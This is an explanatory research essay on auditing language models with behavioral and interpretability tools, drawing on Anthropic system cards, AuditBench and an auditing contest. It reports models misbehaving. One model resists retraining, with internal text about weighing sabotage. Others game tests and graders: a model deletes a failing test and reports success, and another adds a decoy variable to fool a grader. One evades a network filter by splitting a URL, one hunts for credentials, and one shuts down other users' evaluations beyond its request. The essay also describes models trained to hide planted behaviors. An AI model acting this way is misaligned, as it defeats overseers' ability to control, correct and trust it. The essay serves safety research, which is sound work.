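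Anthropic concluded that this feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. If the feature only promoted the action, suppressing it should make the search for credentials less common, and amplifying it should make the search more common. Suppression did reduce the search, and the model kept to ordinary methods. But strong amplification also reduced the search, because the model now called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behavior and stronger amplification led to refusals, as we would expect if the feature represents both.

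Anthropic doesn't say whether it predicted that pattern before seeing it. Editing the prompt would further test the revised hypothesis. If it is right, a warning that reading the program's memory is unsafe should lead to more refusals, and a neutral mention of the technique might make the model more likely to try it.

The June card includes an unresolved disagreement. In a simulated conversation, an investigator led Mythos 5 through a ritual for "releasing" its safety training, then asked whether it would consent to retraining that would prevent this in future. The model calmly declined and said it would not sabotage anything. The autoencoder's text for the same words included "weighing sabotage to avoid its own dissolution of awareness." Anthropic found no matching sabotage in the model's behavior, and cautions that the text may only reflect the conversation's focus on autonomy and retraining.

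| | Mythos Preview and the credentials | Mythos 5 and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The "unsafe code" feature promotes the search | The model considered sabotage while promising not to attempt it |
| Behavioral result | The model tried to extract credentials from memory | It calmly declined to consent, and there was no sabotage |
| Internal result | The feature was active during the search, and strong steering in either direction reduced the search | The autoencoder's text mentioned weighing sabotage |
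| Did researchers test a joint prediction? | Partly: steering refuted the hypothesis and led to a revised one | No |

Researchers could test the second hypothesis in two ways. If Mythos 5 was considering sabotage, it should interfere with the retraining more often when it gets a chance to, and less often when steering suppresses the relevant representation. If the text only reflects the topic, the autoencoder should produce similar phrases when the model reads the same conversation as a story about some other AI.

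### AuditBench: finding planted behaviors

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) measured which tools help an auditor find a hidden behavior. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviors. For example, some favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

Each behavior appears in four models. Two learned it from conversations that demonstrated it, and two from invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all the models not to confess. In one version they only showed the models good answers, and in the other they also penalized confessions.

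The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 configurations and had an extra tool in 12 of them. It finished each investigation with 10 guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model in each configuration.

The most successful tools were behavioral. One, prefilling, forces the model to begin its answer with chosen words. Another has the model write the user's next message, and a third has it continue text outside the chat format. All three worked well only when a helper model wrote varied prompts for them.

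| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest models, which had learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the auditor did 3 to 4 points worse with these tools than with chat alone. No tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest models, which had learned their behavior from conversations and had the stronger training.

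Some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor failed to use, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs where the auditor had text completion without a helper, it never tried the tool. Steering toward honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating those faults. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the format of programming problems. The auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

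These results are a good reason to begin an audit with behavioral tools. They don't show that behavioral evidence should outweigh internal evidence when the two conflict, because the auditor's task was to find a behavior, not to explain one. Internal tools sometimes helped the auditor decide where to look. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the auditor discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because it saw features related to AI governance and asked about AI policy until the bias showed, but two of the behavioral tools with helpers succeeded in 15.

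AuditBench also does not measure false alarms. Every model had a planted behavior, the auditor knew this, and the scoring did not penalize wrong guesses as long as one of the ten was right. A real auditor may be examining a model with nothing to find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviors instilled by narrow training may be easier to detect than ones that develop during ordinary training.

### Finding the cause behind the behaviors

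Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a contest in which auditors had to find the single motive behind dozens of odd behaviors in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 mistaken preferences of reward models (the models that score answers during training). These preferences ranged from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

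The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. But the autoencoder did not help the auditor find significantly more of the odd behaviors.

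In a typical successful audit, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in the response, and then ran the autoencoder on that response. The autoencoder's output described the chocolate as an instance of a known reward-model bias. The auditor used the behavior to decide where to look, and the internal evidence connected that behavior to its cause. This fits with AuditBench, where the auditor had to say what a model did but not why.

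The autoencoder had an important advantage in the contest because it read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. When an autoencoder read a layer two-thirds of the way through, where the same researchers placed theirs in other Claude models, its output mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

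A simpler method also worked when the auditor could search the pretraining data. The auditor often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost at once, and in those cases the autoencoder added nothing. Anthropic describes the contest as a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

### What auditors should write down and check

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that claims about a model's internals can serve as evaluation only if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Someone fixing a fault needs a falsifiable claim about its cause, because otherwise no test could show that they had the wrong cause. Someone looking for bad reasoning behind good answers needs a method that finds the same mechanism each time. An auditor trying to anticipate faults that nobody has seen needs a claim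 that predicts behavior on new inputs.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the third requirement with a neuron that makes a translation masculine. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male", and repeating the test would not rule out either one. Only the "doctor" interpretation would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Testing sentences about female doctors, or about men with other jobs, would show which interpretation is right.

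They also rate four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, and find that none meets all three standards. The ratings are their own judgments. The same method can support both careful and careless claims, so the standards are more useful for assessing particular findings than for rating whole families of methods.

This suggests that before the deciding test, auditors should write down the suspected mechanism and what it predicts for both behavior and internal states. They need to explore the model first, and AuditBench shows that finding the right hypothesis is often the hard part. But writing predictions down could prevent some of the mistakes AuditBench found. For example, one of its models becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The auditor read summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to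 hear. A sycophantic model's enthusiasm should depend on what the user wants, while a model that simply becomes more excited with every turn should do so even when the user asks it to stay calm.

An investigation of Claude Opus 4.6 shows what a well-tested finding looks like, because the claim could have failed at each step. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the autoencoder's text referred to Russian before the word "vodka" had appeared. If the model had already settled on Russian, changing that word shouldn't matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced it with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They found the same early signs in five transcripts, each with a different language. They then suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an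 answer left in its original language, and they found such examples in the data.

Auditors should also try their tools on models with known faults, such as the 56 that AuditBench provides. A few similar models are not enough, because AuditBench's internal tools helped on the easiest models but did harm on harder ones. The set should also include models without the fault, since a tool that elicits a confession from every model would pass any test that used only faulty ones.

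The audit of Mythos Preview lacked a control that could have helped resolve a disagreement between two interpretability tools. During training, the model broke a test that had been passing, deleted the test file, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The autoencoder's text mentioned someone grading the work for about a tenth of the transcript's tokens, but no sparse-autoencoder feature indicated a grader. Anthropic was inclined to believe the text and suspected that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned such a feature. That may be right, and researchers could check by telling the model that a grader will score its work and seeing whether any feature responds. If one does, its inactivity in the original transcript would be evidence against the autoencoder's text.

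A finding can also depend on choices that another competent analyst would have made differently, such as which layer to read. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) proposes a way to report this. The analyst lists all the defensible choices, repeats the analysis with every combination, and calculates

*π*\* = (number of analyses that reach the most common conclusion) / (total number of analyses)

If 70 of 100 analyses agree, *π*\* is 0.70, and the claim would fail a requirement of 90 percent agreement. A regulator wouldn't have to decide which analysis was correct. The proposal is based on experiments with one model and one task. High agreement also doesn't prove a conclusion true, since all the analyses could share a false assumption. Measuring agreement would still have been informative in the auditing contest, where changing the layer changed what the autoencoder revealed.

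A third recommendation is to separate what the transcript shows from what only the tool shows, as Karvonen and colleagues also recommended after their CHIVE experiments. In one test, Mythos 5 was not allowed to access the internet directly, and a filter had rejected its first attempt. It wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable. It then split the web address into fragments that the filter would not recognize. Anyone reading the command can see that it evades the filter. The autoencoder's text described this as a deliberate trick, which adds only a claim about how the model represented what it was doing.

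The tool contributes more in another case. Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a task, but it used them anyway and added an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", to its script. Only the autoencoder's text mentioned an automatic grader, though a reader might suspect without it that the variable was meant to fool one. Anthropic says it did not test whether this hidden reasoning affected what the model wrote.

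Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar effect in Opus 4.6. They told the model that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked it for an odd number. It almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's text and turned the difference into a steering vector. With this vector, the model gave odd numbers much more often, while a random vector had less effect. So a model can act on a reward it doesn't mention. But the behavior depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface, so the result is weak evidence about the macro case.

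Keeping the two sources separate matters most in summaries. In the body of the June card, Anthropic cautions that the autoencoder's text does not by itself establish that the model is reasoning about a concept or acting on it. In the executive summary, Anthropic omits this caution and writes that interpretability analyses indicate the model is "aware" that its reckless actions are transgressive. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* includes a checklist that auditors could use to catch some overstatements of this kind, such as inferring a cause from a probe alone or a general rule from one set of inputs.

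Finally, auditors should report a disagreement they can't resolve as a finding, along with the test most likely to resolve it. Anthropic reported the disagreement in the conversation about retraining by publishing both the calm reply and the alarming text. If it had left out the text because there was no sabotage, or called the model deceptive because of the text, readers would not have known the question was open.

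### Deciding before the disagreement is settled

Someone may have to decide whether to release a model while the evidence still conflicts. Anthropic gave itself 24 hours to test an early version of Mythos Preview for alignment before letting staff use it in tools that could act on the company's systems. Its teams ran about a dozen assessments at once, including audits in invented scenarios, similar audits with the model's recognition of tests suppressed, and a replay of a week of real coding requests. They found no coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

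The most concerning behavior appeared later, during monitored use inside the company. For instance, when a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down similar evaluations for every user. Anthropic concluded that the review had not tested the model hard enough in long working sessions, partly because its automated auditor has trouble imitating them. Prioritizing either behavioral or internal evidence over the other would not have fixed that problem. Anthropic still thinks the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it.

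How likely a model is to have a fault is a question about the evidence. Whether to release it also depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability of a fault, *M* the cost of releasing a faulty model, and *F* the cost of delaying a sound one. Delay is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 5 percent of similar models have the fault. The behavioral test flags 40 percent of faulty models and 5 percent of sound ones. The internal test flags 70 percent of faulty models and 10 percent of sound ones. The two tests make their errors independently, and delaying a sound model costs $5 million.

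If only the internal test flags the model, the probability of a fault is

(0.05 × 0.6 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.19.

The same calculation for the other results gives this table:

| Result | Probability of a fault | If a missed fault costs $10 million | If it costs $25 million | If it costs $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither test flags the model | 1% | Release | Release | Release |
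| Only the behavioral test does | 12% | Release | Release | Delay |
| Only the internal test does | 19% | Release | Delay | Delay |
| Both tests do | 75% | Delay | Delay | Delay |

When the tests disagree, the model is probably sound, whichever test flagged it. A company could still be right to delay, because a missed fault may do far more harm than a false alarm. But a company that delays should not announce that the model is faulty, and one that goes ahead should not claim to have shown that the flag was a mistake.

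The company can also reduce the cost of a missed fault by monitoring the model or limiting what it can do. If monitoring cut the cost from $50 million to $25 million, a behavioral flag alone would no longer justify a delay, but an internal flag would.

Estimates of how often a test works can change the decision as much as costs do. If the internal test caught only 20 percent of faulty models, a flag from that test alone would mean a 6 percent chance of a fault, and release would be the better choice in all three columns. AuditBench shows that such estimates are uncertain: average success across its tools ranged from 51.3 percent on the easiest type of model to 22.2 percent on the hardest. A model might also mislead both kinds of test, so it is less reassuring than the table suggests when neither finds a fault.

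### Do auditors need a simpler rule?

Auditors could object that they have no time to weigh assumptions and probabilities case by case. A rule such as "act on the internal test" is quick, treats every developer alike, and is easy for a regulator to check. It also removes the temptation to dismiss a test by questioning its assumptions, which a company that wants to release a flagged model can always find a way to do.

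These are good reasons to have a simple rule for action, and each column of the table provides one. If a missed fault costs $10 million, the rule is to delay only when both tests flag the model. At $50 million, it is to delay when either does. At $25 million, the best rule in this example is to follow the internal test, but if the two tests' error rates were swapped, it would be to follow the behavioral test. A company and an outside reviewer can agree on which column applies before the audit starts, which leaves less room for excuses afterward. They can then apply the rule without settling which test was right, and keep investigating after the decision.

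Always favoring one kind of evidence in audits is hard to defend. In AuditBench, the same internal tools helped with some models and hurt with others, and an auditor won't know in advance which group a new model resembles.

A developer could still choose numbers that favor release, so error rates should come from trials on models with and without known faults, and people outside the company should check the costs. For the worst harms, any rule for choosing between the tests may be inadequate. If a missed fault would cost $5 billion, delay is the better choice whenever the probability of a fault is above 0.1 percent. In the example, that probability is still 1 percent when neither test flags the model, so before release the company would need better tests or a way to limit the damage.
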